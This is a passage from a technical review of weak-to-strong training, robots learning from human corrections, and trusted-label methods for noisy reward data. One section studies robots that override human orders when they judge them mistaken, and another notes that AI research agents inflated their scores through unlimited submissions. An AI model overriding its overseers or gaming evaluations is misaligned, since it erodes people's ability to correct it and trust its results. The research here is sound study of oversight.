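A student that fits weak labels closely also learns the supervisor's errors. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. If $f$ is the probability that the student gives to the first answer, and $f_w$ is the supervisor's probability, the loss is

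$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f}_t)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. The term $\hat{f}_t$ is a pseudo-label. It equals 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The student therefore trains on a mixture of the supervisor's labels and its own answers, and the weight $\alpha$ sets the proportions.

Burns and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that exactly half of each batch fell above it, because the two answers were about equally common in their data. This also prevents the pseudo-labels from all becoming the same answer. The weight rose steadily from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

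The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also lowered accuracy on some tasks.

Other methods worked better for chess and reward modelling. For chess, Burns and colleagues trained a series of increasingly large models, each on the labels of the one before. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. Also stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

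### How far students copied their supervisors' errors

A student that answered every question correctly would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor 60% of the time. With ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

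The confidence loss reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. It also made it less important when training stopped. For language tasks with a large gap between the models, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop added 15 points of PGR with ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to predict. They tested this with science questions, using a supervisor that relied on a subset of the student's features. The student could easily reproduce this supervisor's errors, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When they replaced these errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its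 labels.

In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, so that the student could copy it without predicting it. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. They warn that their results could be too optimistic, because future models may be very good at predicting human errors.

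### What pretraining contributes

The confidence loss uses the same kind of feedback that led self-trained language models to collapse into confident agreement. It can help here because the student's initial predictions come from pretraining, not from the noisy labels. If those predictions were wrong on 10% of questions and the supervisor's labels on 40%, with independent errors, the student would be right in 86% of their disagreements. RIME's warm start also gives a reward model initial predictions before it receives any labels, but they are about novelty and carry no information about what people prefer.

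Research on the differences between the models supports this explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the answers of supervisors and students before training, then trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks with the confidence loss. The gains depended on both the models' accuracy and how well their knowledge complemented each other. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which the student learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and uses its broader pretraining to learn features that the supervisor cannot capture.

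Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their students may have seen similar questions during pretraining, which would make correct answers unusually easy to bring out. The image experiment partly answers this concern, because its student had never seen a classification label and still recovered 42% of the gap.

Pretraining may be less informative about preferences. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels that fit a model's own understanding of the task. A 70-billion-parameter model labelled pairs of poems for an invented person who prefers poems that mention the sun. The model was not told about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. If a student has no way of knowing a preference, its disagreement with the labels is not evidence that they are wrong. This may partly explain the poor results on reward modelling, although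 Burns and colleagues leave the cause open.

### When the student is confidently wrong

Suppose the student is the model from the worked example, which gives A a probability of 0.82 although 80% of the labels favour B. With the threshold at 0.5, the student's pseudo-label is A, and the average push is

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.2 + \alpha - 0.82$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the push is −0.22, which is in the right direction, but it shrinks to zero as the probability of A falls to 0.6, so the student still ranks A first. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the probability settles at 0.80. The student keeps ranking A first at any $\alpha$ above 0.375, and at 0.75 it would do so even if every label favoured B. Like early-learning regularisation, the confidence loss can therefore entrench a mistake without discarding any labels.

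Introducing the loss gradually gives some protection. If the weight rises to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, it stays below 0.375 for the first tenth, when the labels can still change the student's ranking. If the student makes 100 updates on this comparison, spread evenly over training, it ranks B first after four updates. Its pseudo-label then becomes B, and the confidence loss reinforces the correction. A student that first trains on the comparison later would keep the mistake, unless related examples had already corrected its ranking.

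No published experiment seems to test directly whether weak-to-strong training entrenches a model's early mistakes. Burns and colleagues reversed the labels that a well-trained large model was most confidently right about, but this tests the opposite case, where the student should overrule its labels. Some of their language tasks come closer. On these, larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on correct labels, perhaps because pretraining favoured a wrong answer, and the confidence loss could lower accuracy further. But these results are accuracies for whole tasks, which cannot show whether a model kept its early mistakes.

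Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied what happens when a model's strongest association is not the truth. They gave Llama 3.1 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and made a randomly chosen one stand out, either by having a character in the prompt agree with it or by adding extra punctuation. They then applied methods that draw out a model's own judgement, using either no labels or labels from a much easier task. Accuracy fell most when the added feature was most noticeable to the model. In another test, most methods sorted political statements by leaning even when they prompted the model to judge whether the statements were true.

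None of the methods was reliable, and combining them helped only partly. This shows that a pretrained model's most prominent prediction can be about the wrong thing. But Canavan and colleagues did not test the confidence loss, and their student models had no weak task labels that could have corrected them.

Researchers could test the confidence loss directly by training a student to make a known mistake on one type of question, then training copies of it on mostly correct labels, with and without the loss.

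### Later results

The large gain from the confidence loss has not reappeared in later work, which used much smaller models. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama student on labels from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. As EleutherAI points out, Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at about this scale.

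Two studies tested the confidence loss on preference data. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a modest improvement when GPT-2 models learned to recognise the more harmless of two answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used the same harmlessness dataset with students of up to 14 billion parameters. The confidence loss did less than 0.4 points worse than ordinary training for five of six pairs of models, but accuracy was already between 93% and 97%, which left little room for improvement. On HH-RLHF, where accuracy was below 70%, it did better for all six pairs, by 0.04 to 1.7 points.

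Yao and colleagues had more success with reverse losses, which swap the student's and supervisor's predictions in the formula. Ordinary cross-entropy penalises a student for giving a low probability to any answer that has some probability under the supervisor, whereas a reverse loss mainly penalises it for favouring answers that the supervisor rates as unlikely. The student can therefore learn mainly from the supervisor's confident predictions. Reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence beat the ordinary version in all 12 comparisons using GPT-2 models.

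Reverse losses would also correct the mistake in the worked example. If the supervisor gives A a probability of 0.2, the push is −0.43 with reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence and −0.20 with reverse cross-entropy. Both pushes weaken as the student approaches certainty, much as the push from mean absolute error does. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse losses may amplify a supervisor's biases or extreme errors.

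In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a much larger gain on preference data, using methods invented by AI agents. The researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel then reached 97% in five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, looks for a direction in the student's activations that separates good answers from bad ones, and sharply discounts weak labels that disagree with it. This method is close to a noise filter, and it worked because the student's activations contained useful information about the answers.

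These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. The best method also worked on mathematics and code. A second method, which relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried another of the methods on a production Claude model, the score rose by half a point, which could be chance. They attribute the small gain to weak preference signals from the base model.

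EleutherAI had less success with filtering. Its researchers trained simple classifiers on the student's activations and dropped the 10% of weak labels that these classifiers contradicted most. Students trained on the remaining labels generally did worse than students trained on all of them. Relabelling the data twice with the trained student didn't consistently improve results either. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds a student would settle on whatever pattern is most prominent to it, even if that pattern has nothing to do with the task.

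*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) selects labels without relying on the student's predictions. It trains a small network, using correct labels from a different dataset, to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels is correct. It then trains the student only on the labels with the highest scores. A student with 13 billion parameters reached 80.9% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% with correct labels. Choosing the labels on which the supervisor was most confident gave only 75.1%, since a supervisor can be confident when it is wrong.

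### When theory guarantees an improvement

Yao and colleagues prove that a student trained with reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence will outperform its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The proof assumes that training changes only the student's final layer, and that some setting of that layer gives the right answer to every question. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, so the student's initial predictions don't affect the result. Those predictions do matter under the confidence loss, because its pseudo-labels depend on them.

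Xu and colleagues need fewer assumptions. They show that, on average,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement} + \epsilon$$

The student is sure to improve on its supervisor only if the two disagree by more than $\epsilon$. The size of $\epsilon$ depends on the student's distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from an average of the supervisors that could have produced it. Xu and colleagues conclude that confident predictions help a student beat its supervisor. But a student that is confidently wrong is far from the truth, and if it also resists its labels, it may be far from the average supervisor. $\epsilon$ can then be so large that the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement.

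Developers therefore cannot tell from disagreement alone whether a student is correcting its supervisor or ignoring a correction. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for simple linear students. It constructs two situations with identical questions, supervisors' labels and student predictions. Training on one supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in the first situation and worse in the second. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two, so developers need some correct labels to know whether the student should overrule its supervisor.

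## Robots that infer how far to trust a correction

A person can correct a robot by pushing its arm. Unlike a preference label, a push gives clues, through its direction and force, to what the person was trying to change. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a robot uses these clues to estimate how far to trust each push.

They were concerned more with robots that cannot represent what a person wants than with careless people. In their example, a woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot doesn't measure its distance from people, but it does measure the height of the cup it is carrying, and her push also lowers the cup. If the robot learns from every push, it will conclude that she wants the cup closer to the table. Its hypothesis space, the set of goals it can represent, is misspecified because it doesn't contain her goal.

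### A model of the person who pushes

The robot judges a path by its features, which are measurable properties such as the cup's distance from the table, added up along the path. If $\Phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the list of their weights, the path's cost is $\theta \cdot \Phi$, and the robot follows the path with the lowest cost. When a push changes the path from $\xi_R$ to $\xi_H$, a robot that always learns updates its weights by

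$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the push lowers the cup, the weight on distance from the table rises, and the robot plans lower paths from then on.

Bobu and colleagues assume that people tend to choose a push $u$ that produces a good path with little effort:

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,[\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) + \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2]}$$

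The number $\lambda$ sets how much effort matters, and $\beta$ sets how closely people follow the rule. At $\beta = 0$ they push at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best push. Earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, but here the robot infers it. A low value means that no goal in the hypothesis space explains the push well.

The robot learns little from a push that no goal explains, because it infers a low $\beta$, which makes the push about equally likely under every goal. Suppose the new path's reward is one unit higher under one goal than under another. Ignoring the normalising terms, the push raises the odds of the first goal over the second by a factor of $e^\beta$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 2$ and 1.1 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0$ the factor is 1, and the robot's beliefs don't change.

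Inferring $\beta$ and $\theta$ together takes too long while the arm is moving, so the robot estimates $\beta$ first. It works out the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares the effort:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose the robot knows only about height, and someone pushes with a force of 1 downwards and 3 sideways. The squared effort is 10, although a straight push would have lowered the cup just as far with an effort of 1. If the sideways force had been only 0.3, the excess effort would have been 0.09 instead of 9, and $\hat\beta$ would have been 100 times higher.

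The robot uses practice pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew to convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the new push concerned a feature it knows. It then multiplies the update by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. This weight falls gradually as the push becomes harder to explain, unlike a threshold that drops labels outright.

### Experiments with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup. Each person pushed once per run, to change the cup's angle or its distance from the table or the person. The researchers later calculated $\hat\beta$ with different features removed from the robot's list. The estimates were significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to change. Pushes meant to change a missing feature still changed the listed ones appreciably, so a robot that learned from every push would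 have drawn false conclusions.

In the main study, another 12 people taught the robot in real time. In two tasks it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, then corrected both a robot that discounted pushes it couldn't explain and one that learned from every push.

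When the feature was missing, the discounting robot's path was significantly closer to the desired one, as measured by the features (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less during learning. When the robot knew the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). These p-values do not show how large the benefit was, and a study of 12 people could easily miss a small disadvantage to discounting.

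Participants gave more mixed ratings. They reported less unintended learning from the discounting robot, but did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That would make sense if discounting prevented new mistakes without teaching the robot the concern it was missing.

### What discounting protects and what it loses

On a favourable reading, discounting the woman's push keeps the robot from learning something false. The robot had no feature for distance from people, so it could not have learned her real preference from the push even if it always learned from corrections. Discounting therefore does not entrench the error in this case.

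But the robot still doesn't learn from the correction. It keeps moving too close to her however often she pushes it away, because its model lacks the feature that would explain her pushes. Bobu and colleagues call their method a first step and say that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature and add it to its model.

Discounting could entrench an error if the robot knows the feature but misjudges the push. The weight $w$ depends on the robot's current beliefs as well as on effort. If $p$ is the probability that the push concerned a known feature and $\Delta\Phi$ is the change in features, then

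$$w = \frac{p\,e^{-\theta' \cdot \Delta\Phi}}{p\,e^{-\theta' \cdot \Delta\Phi} + (1-p)\,g}$$

where $g$ is the probability density of such a change if the push had nothing to do with the known features. A push that raises a feature the robot considers very costly therefore counts for less. With one feature, a change of 1, $p = 0.9$, $g = 0.21$ and a small step size, the push gets 94% of its normal influence if the robot's weight on the feature is 1, but 23% if the weight is 5 and 0.2% if it is 10. A robot that was strongly and wrongly averse to something would be slow to learn otherwise, even from an efficient push.

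These settings are invented, and the danger may be small in practice. The robots in the study began with wrong weights and still learned about known features roughly as well as the robot that always learned. Bobu and colleagues also restricted the range of the weights, which limits how strongly the robot can resist. People usually push only when they are dissatisfied, so few pushes would confirm the mistake, and it would probably delay learning rather than send it in the wrong direction.

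### When the estimate of trust is wrong

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot can process these afterwards, so it has time to infer $\beta$ and $\theta$ together. It compared 19 combinations of weights on three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop) at nine levels of $\beta$.

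The method worked well in the clear cases. When 12 people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the demonstrations led the robot to the right goal with high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot did not measure, it had low confidence in every goal.

From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently but wrongly concluded that the laptop was what mattered. Discounting cannot prevent this error, because a known feature explains the demonstration well.

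In the other case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot did measure that distance. They lowered the cup gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured moving it down to the table immediately. A single natural demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at any goal, and the robot could clearly identify the right one only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence can mean that the robot lacks the right goal or that its model of human behaviour is wrong. They also warn that a richer hypothesis space makes missing goals harder to detect, because some wrong goal will usually fit any single demonstration. A large neural network can represent far more goals than three weighted features can, so it may rarely fail to fit a correction.

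### Asking about an unexplained correction

The 2020 paper suggests that a robot could either dismiss corrections it cannot explain or stop and ask. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) develops the second idea. When $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, a person holds its arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

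Every point on a trace should have a higher feature value than the points after it, so a few traces provide many comparisons. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 points, so ten of them give more than 7,000 ordered pairs. The robot trains a small neural network on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula and adds the new feature with a weight of zero. It then returns to the original push, which it could not explain before, and uses it to learn how much the new feature matters.

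When an expert taught a real robot arm, this method came closer to the true reward than learning a neural-network reward from full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. In simulation, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features that were far better than random and not significantly worse than the expert's. However, the experimenters told them which feature to teach. People who push a robot because something feels wrong may find it harder to identify the missing feature, or to demonstrate one as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer 2022 version, also applies the method when the robot is not learning in real time.

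Even a deliberate trace can be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a cup next to the laptop and generated traces that moved the arm away from both. None of the four models they tested learned that only the laptop mattered. When they instead kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one model learned roughly the right feature. They have not yet tested whether ordinary users would choose to correct a robot this way.

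Speech can also clarify the reason for a correction. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a language model to propose missing features and checks them against people's demonstrations. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person might say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model checks whether the robot's features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it writes code for a new feature. It can also broaden "laptop" to all electronics and remove features it labels irrelevant. The language model's output now fills the role of $\hat\beta$, so if the model wrongly classifies the existing features as sufficient, the robot still has no feature for the person's concern.

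A robot can also ask about features it already knows. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot look for features that varied widely between demonstrations. This variation could mean that the person either didn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. The robot then named the feature it was unsure about and asked for more demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues tested the question with 12 people and a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after the robot named the feature raised the learned reward's performance by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. The gain depended on the robot treating the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the feature it had named. When they applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences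 were no longer significant. The question therefore seems to help largely because the robot knows which feature the answer is about. In this study, the robot always named the right feature.

### When a robot should override an order

Learning from a correction is different from obeying it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and decides whether to follow them. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

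In their model, people usually order the best action but sometimes make mistakes. One robot always obeys, while another estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best. Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot's model is correct and it uses the information optimally, it does at least as well as the obedient one on average, and better overall unless the person never makes mistakes. The less reliable the person, the more the robot eventually gains from overriding orders, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

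The proof assumes that each decision is independent of the last and, more importantly, that the robot's model is right. A wrong guess about how often people make mistakes can be harmless. If the robot chooses the preferences that make the orders most probable, the wrong guess multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number, which doesn't change its ranking of actions. If the robot also starts with prior beliefs, a wrong guess can matter, because it changes how much evidence the robot needs to abandon them.

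Missing features are a more serious problem. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features the robot knows. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others. If the person orders it for a reason the robot doesn't measure, the robot will treat the order as a mistake. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few, although Bobu and colleagues' warning about rich hypothesis spaces suggests that extra features also make it harder to notice any that are still missing.

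Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. A robot with the right features would have followed nearly all of them, so if the robot would not have followed many of them, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

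When they can't make sense of people's behaviour, Bobu and colleagues' robot ignores the correction, while Milli and colleagues' robot follows orders. These opposite responses to similar evidence are compatible, because a robot can let the woman move its arm away from her now without concluding anything about the height of the cup. She would still have to push the arm again next time, unless the robot also asked her what it was missing.

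## Trusted labels and held-out validation

Developers of reward models can have experts carefully check a small number of labels, much as a robot that cannot explain a push can ask the person what it meant. If developers prevent the filter from dropping, discounting or flipping these trusted labels, the labels can correct a model that rejects every other correction. They also provide information that developers could not get from any number of ordinary labels.

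### What noisy labels cannot show

In the worked example, the model gives the longer answer, A, a probability of 0.82, while 80% of the labels favour B. Suppose now that A contains a surprising claim, and that the developers see only the labels and don't know whether the claim is true. One possibility is that the claim is false and the model is wrong:

| Type of pair | Better answer | Chance that a label is wrong | Share of labels for A |
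|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | A | 20% | 80% |
| A contains a surprising claim | B | 20% | 20% |

The other possibility is that the claim is true and most annotators mistake it for an error:

| Type of pair | Better answer | Chance that a label is wrong | Share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | A | 20% | 80% |
| A contains a surprising claim | A | 80% | 20% |

The labels are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the labels has to treat the cases alike. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 20%.

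*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example in which 70% of an item's labels are positive. The true label may always be positive, with 30% of the labels wrong, or it may be positive 70% of the time, with annotators mislabelling 10% of the positive cases and 23% of the negative ones. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, it takes three independent labels per item to tell such cases apart. Here, all three labels would be positive 34% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

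Even then, the labels show only how consistent the annotators are, not whether they are consistently right or wrong. The mathematical result holds "up to label permutation", so swapping the names of the two answers fits the data equally well. The two tables above differ by exactly such a swap, so even a hundred labels per pair would not distinguish them.

Most methods get around this limit by assuming something about the errors. If every pair has the same error rate, below one half, the second table is impossible and B must be better. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still assumes that error rates depend only on the true class. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lets the rates vary between examples but assumes that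 similar examples have similar rates. That assumption rules out erratic errors, but not a mistake that annotators make on a whole group of similar answers.

*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) makes the more optimistic claim that the most probable true label, unlike the true label itself, is easy to infer from noisy data. That can hold when annotators usually label each kind of example correctly. But the most probable answer is B in the first table and A in the second, so no method can infer it correctly in both cases.

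Another approach is to borrow labels from similar examples. Liu and colleagues cite image experiments in which more than 99% of images had the same true label as their two nearest neighbours when similarity was measured by a network trained on clean labels. The share fell to around 80% with a network trained on noisy labels, so a model's mistakes can also affect which examples it treats as similar.

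### How many trusted labels free a stuck model

Trusted labels break the tie directly. Suppose experts check the claim, find that it is false, and label B as better. The filter still drops the ordinary B labels, because the model gives them a probability below 0.25, but it has to keep the trusted ones. If there are $c$ trusted labels for every noisy label on this comparison, the model's probability for A settles at

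$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + c}$$

The model recovers only if this falls below 0.75, the point of no return, which requires $c$ to exceed 6.7%. With 100 noisy labels, six trusted ones leave the model stuck at 0.77, while seven bring it down to 0.74. The filter then readmits the ordinary B labels, which complete the correction. The number of trusted labels needed doesn't depend on the model's initial confidence, although a more confident model takes longer to recover.

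Using slightly more trusted labels than the minimum saves many updates. Starting from 0.82, the model needs about 45 updates to pass the point of no return with 7% trusted labels, but only 12 with 10%. If the filter flips improbable labels instead of dropping them, every noisy label becomes an A label, and the developers need one trusted label for every three noisy ones.

These percentages apply to the comparison that the model gets wrong, not to the whole dataset. If developers check a random 5% of all their labels, this comparison has, on average, 5 trusted labels for every 95 noisy ones. The model then settles at 0.79 and remains stuck. Counting each trusted label twice would be enough to free it.

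### Gold loss correction

Trusted labels can also be used to estimate how often the other labels are wrong. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) do this with a method called gold loss correction. They train a classifier on the noisy labels alone, run it on the trusted examples of each class, and average its predictions. If the average probability of "dog" on trusted pictures of cats is 30%, they estimate that annotators label 30% of cats as dogs. They then train a new classifier, adjusting its predictions by these error rates before comparing them with the noisy labels. They don't adjust its predictions on the trusted examples.

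The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the labels trusted. Each figure is the test error averaged over noise levels from 0% to 100%. The third row shows an earlier correction that estimates the label error rates without trusted labels.

| Training method | Uniform errors | Each class mistaken for one other |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| All labels, no correction | 31.9% | 53.3% |
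| Correction without trusted labels | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Gold loss correction | 9.0% | 6.6% |

The trusted labels improved the correction by only 0.1 points when errors were uniform, but made a difference of 32 points when every error in a class moved the label to the same other class. At the higher noise levels in that second test, most labels for a class are wrong in the same way, which cannot be detected from the noisy labels alone.

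The benefit was smaller when the errors depended on the image. Hendrycks and colleagues took labels from a weak classifier that was 40% accurate. Gold loss correction reduced the test error from 27.1% to 21.9% with 5% trusted labels, and from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1%.

Gold loss correction does not entrench the mistake in the worked example, because it keeps every label. If it estimated a 10% error rate for the whole dataset, the average push at 0.82 would be −0.36, and the model would settle at 0.125. But it would do the same if the claim were true and the annotators were wrong, because it reduces the trusted labels to one error rate per class and so loses the information about which comparisons have the errors. Only the small influence of the trusted labels as training examples would differ between the two cases.

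### Learning which labels to weight

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) uses trusted labels to choose a weight for each noisy label. The paper argues that correcting biased training data is "inherently ill-defined" without an unbiased set of examples to aim for. For each batch, the method calculates whether training on each noisy label would raise or lower the loss on the trusted set. Labels that would lower it are weighted in proportion to how much they help, and the rest get zero weight. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

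In the worked example, this method can work with a single trusted B label. Training on the noisy B labels lowers the loss on the trusted one, so the noisy B labels get positive weights and the A labels get zero weight, however confident the model is in A.

If the trusted set contains no such comparison, the method could cause the problem it is meant to solve. For example, the trusted pairs might all be ordinary ones in which the longer answer is better. Training on a noisy B label, which favours a shorter answer, may then slightly raise the loss on those pairs. If it does, the method would give the correct B labels a weight of zero and keep the A labels, as the dropping filter does.

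Ren and colleagues found that their reweighting method needed very few trusted labels when the errors were simple. They changed 40% of CIFAR-10 labels to a single class and gave the method 10 clean images per class. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 86.7%, and using only 15 clean images in total lowered it by two points. But stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same clean images reached 85.2%, so most of the gain did not require learned weights. With 40% uniform noise, random weights raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.1%, while learned weights with 1,000 clean images reached 86.9%. Accuracy under uniform noise is therefore a poor measure of how well a method uses its trusted labels.

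*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) also learns weights from trusted labels, but each example's weight depends only on its loss. The method uses the trusted labels to train a small neural network that maps loss to weight. Shu and colleagues wanted a method that could favour high-loss examples when some classes are rare and low-loss examples when many labels are wrong.

In the worked example, a single curve gives a correct B label the same weight as any wrong label with the same loss. If most high-loss labels in the dataset are wrong, the best curve for the average trusted example will discount them all, including correct B labels. At 0.82, the model starts learning in the wrong direction once B labels get less than about 5.5% of the weight of A labels. Trusted labels improve the filter on average, but it still can't distinguish corrections from errors with the same loss.

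*CMW-Net* (2022) extends this method by taking each example's class into account. To apply it to preference data, developers would have to define the groups themselves, as with other class-based remedies.

### Scoring labels with a model that has not seen them

Confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab, uses no trusted labels. Cleanlab is the tool that flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others. This prevents a model from giving a wrong label a high probability merely because it has memorised that label.

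The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the models give that class on examples with that label. It counts an example labelled "cat" as a mislabelled dog if the probability of "dog" is above the threshold for dogs. This keeps a model that is overconfident about dogs in general from flagging too many cats.

Like the ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF, the cross-validation models can all make the same mistake about a rare comparison. In the worked example, if they all give A a probability of 0.82 and the threshold is 0.8, the method flags the correct B labels.

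Northcutt and colleagues recognise that the main difficulty is distinguishing the model's errors from the annotators'. They assume that annotators' errors depend only on the true class, as when people mistake a leopard for a jaguar more often than for a bathtub. In preference data, the class is usually just whether the first or second answer is better, which gives no indication of why an annotator might be wrong.

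### CleanRM

*CleanRM*, published in October 2026, uses trusted labels to estimate a separate error rate for each answer. It works with ratings of single answers as good or bad, instead of comparisons between two answers. A small neural network predicts two numbers for each answer: the chance $\mu$ that an annotator would rate it bad if it were good, and the chance $\nu$ that an annotator would rate it good if it were bad. If $r$ is the observed rating, 1 for good and 0 for bad, the recovered rating is

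$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.3$, an observed "good" becomes 1.17 and an observed "bad" becomes −0.5. These values average to the correct rewards. Annotators would rate a bad answer good 30% of the time, so its average reward is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5, which is zero. A good answer averages 1.

CleanRM trains the network by comparing the recovered ratings with the trusted ones. It pairs noisy examples with trusted examples of similar meaning using optimal transport, the matching technique SelectiveRM also uses, and adjusts the error rates until the ratings agree. It then trains a reward model with a loss like robust DPO's, but with separate error rates for each answer.

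The reward model being trained isn't used to estimate the error rates, so its mistakes don't make the method treat a label as unreliable. The contents of the trusted set matter more. If all the long answers in it are accurate, the method may match long, inaccurate answers to them and treat correct "bad" ratings as errors. Adding long, inaccurate answers that experts rated bad can teach the method that ordinary "bad" ratings of such answers are usually correct. The proof that CleanRM finds the right error rates assumes that the trusted set contains both good and bad examples close to every answer.

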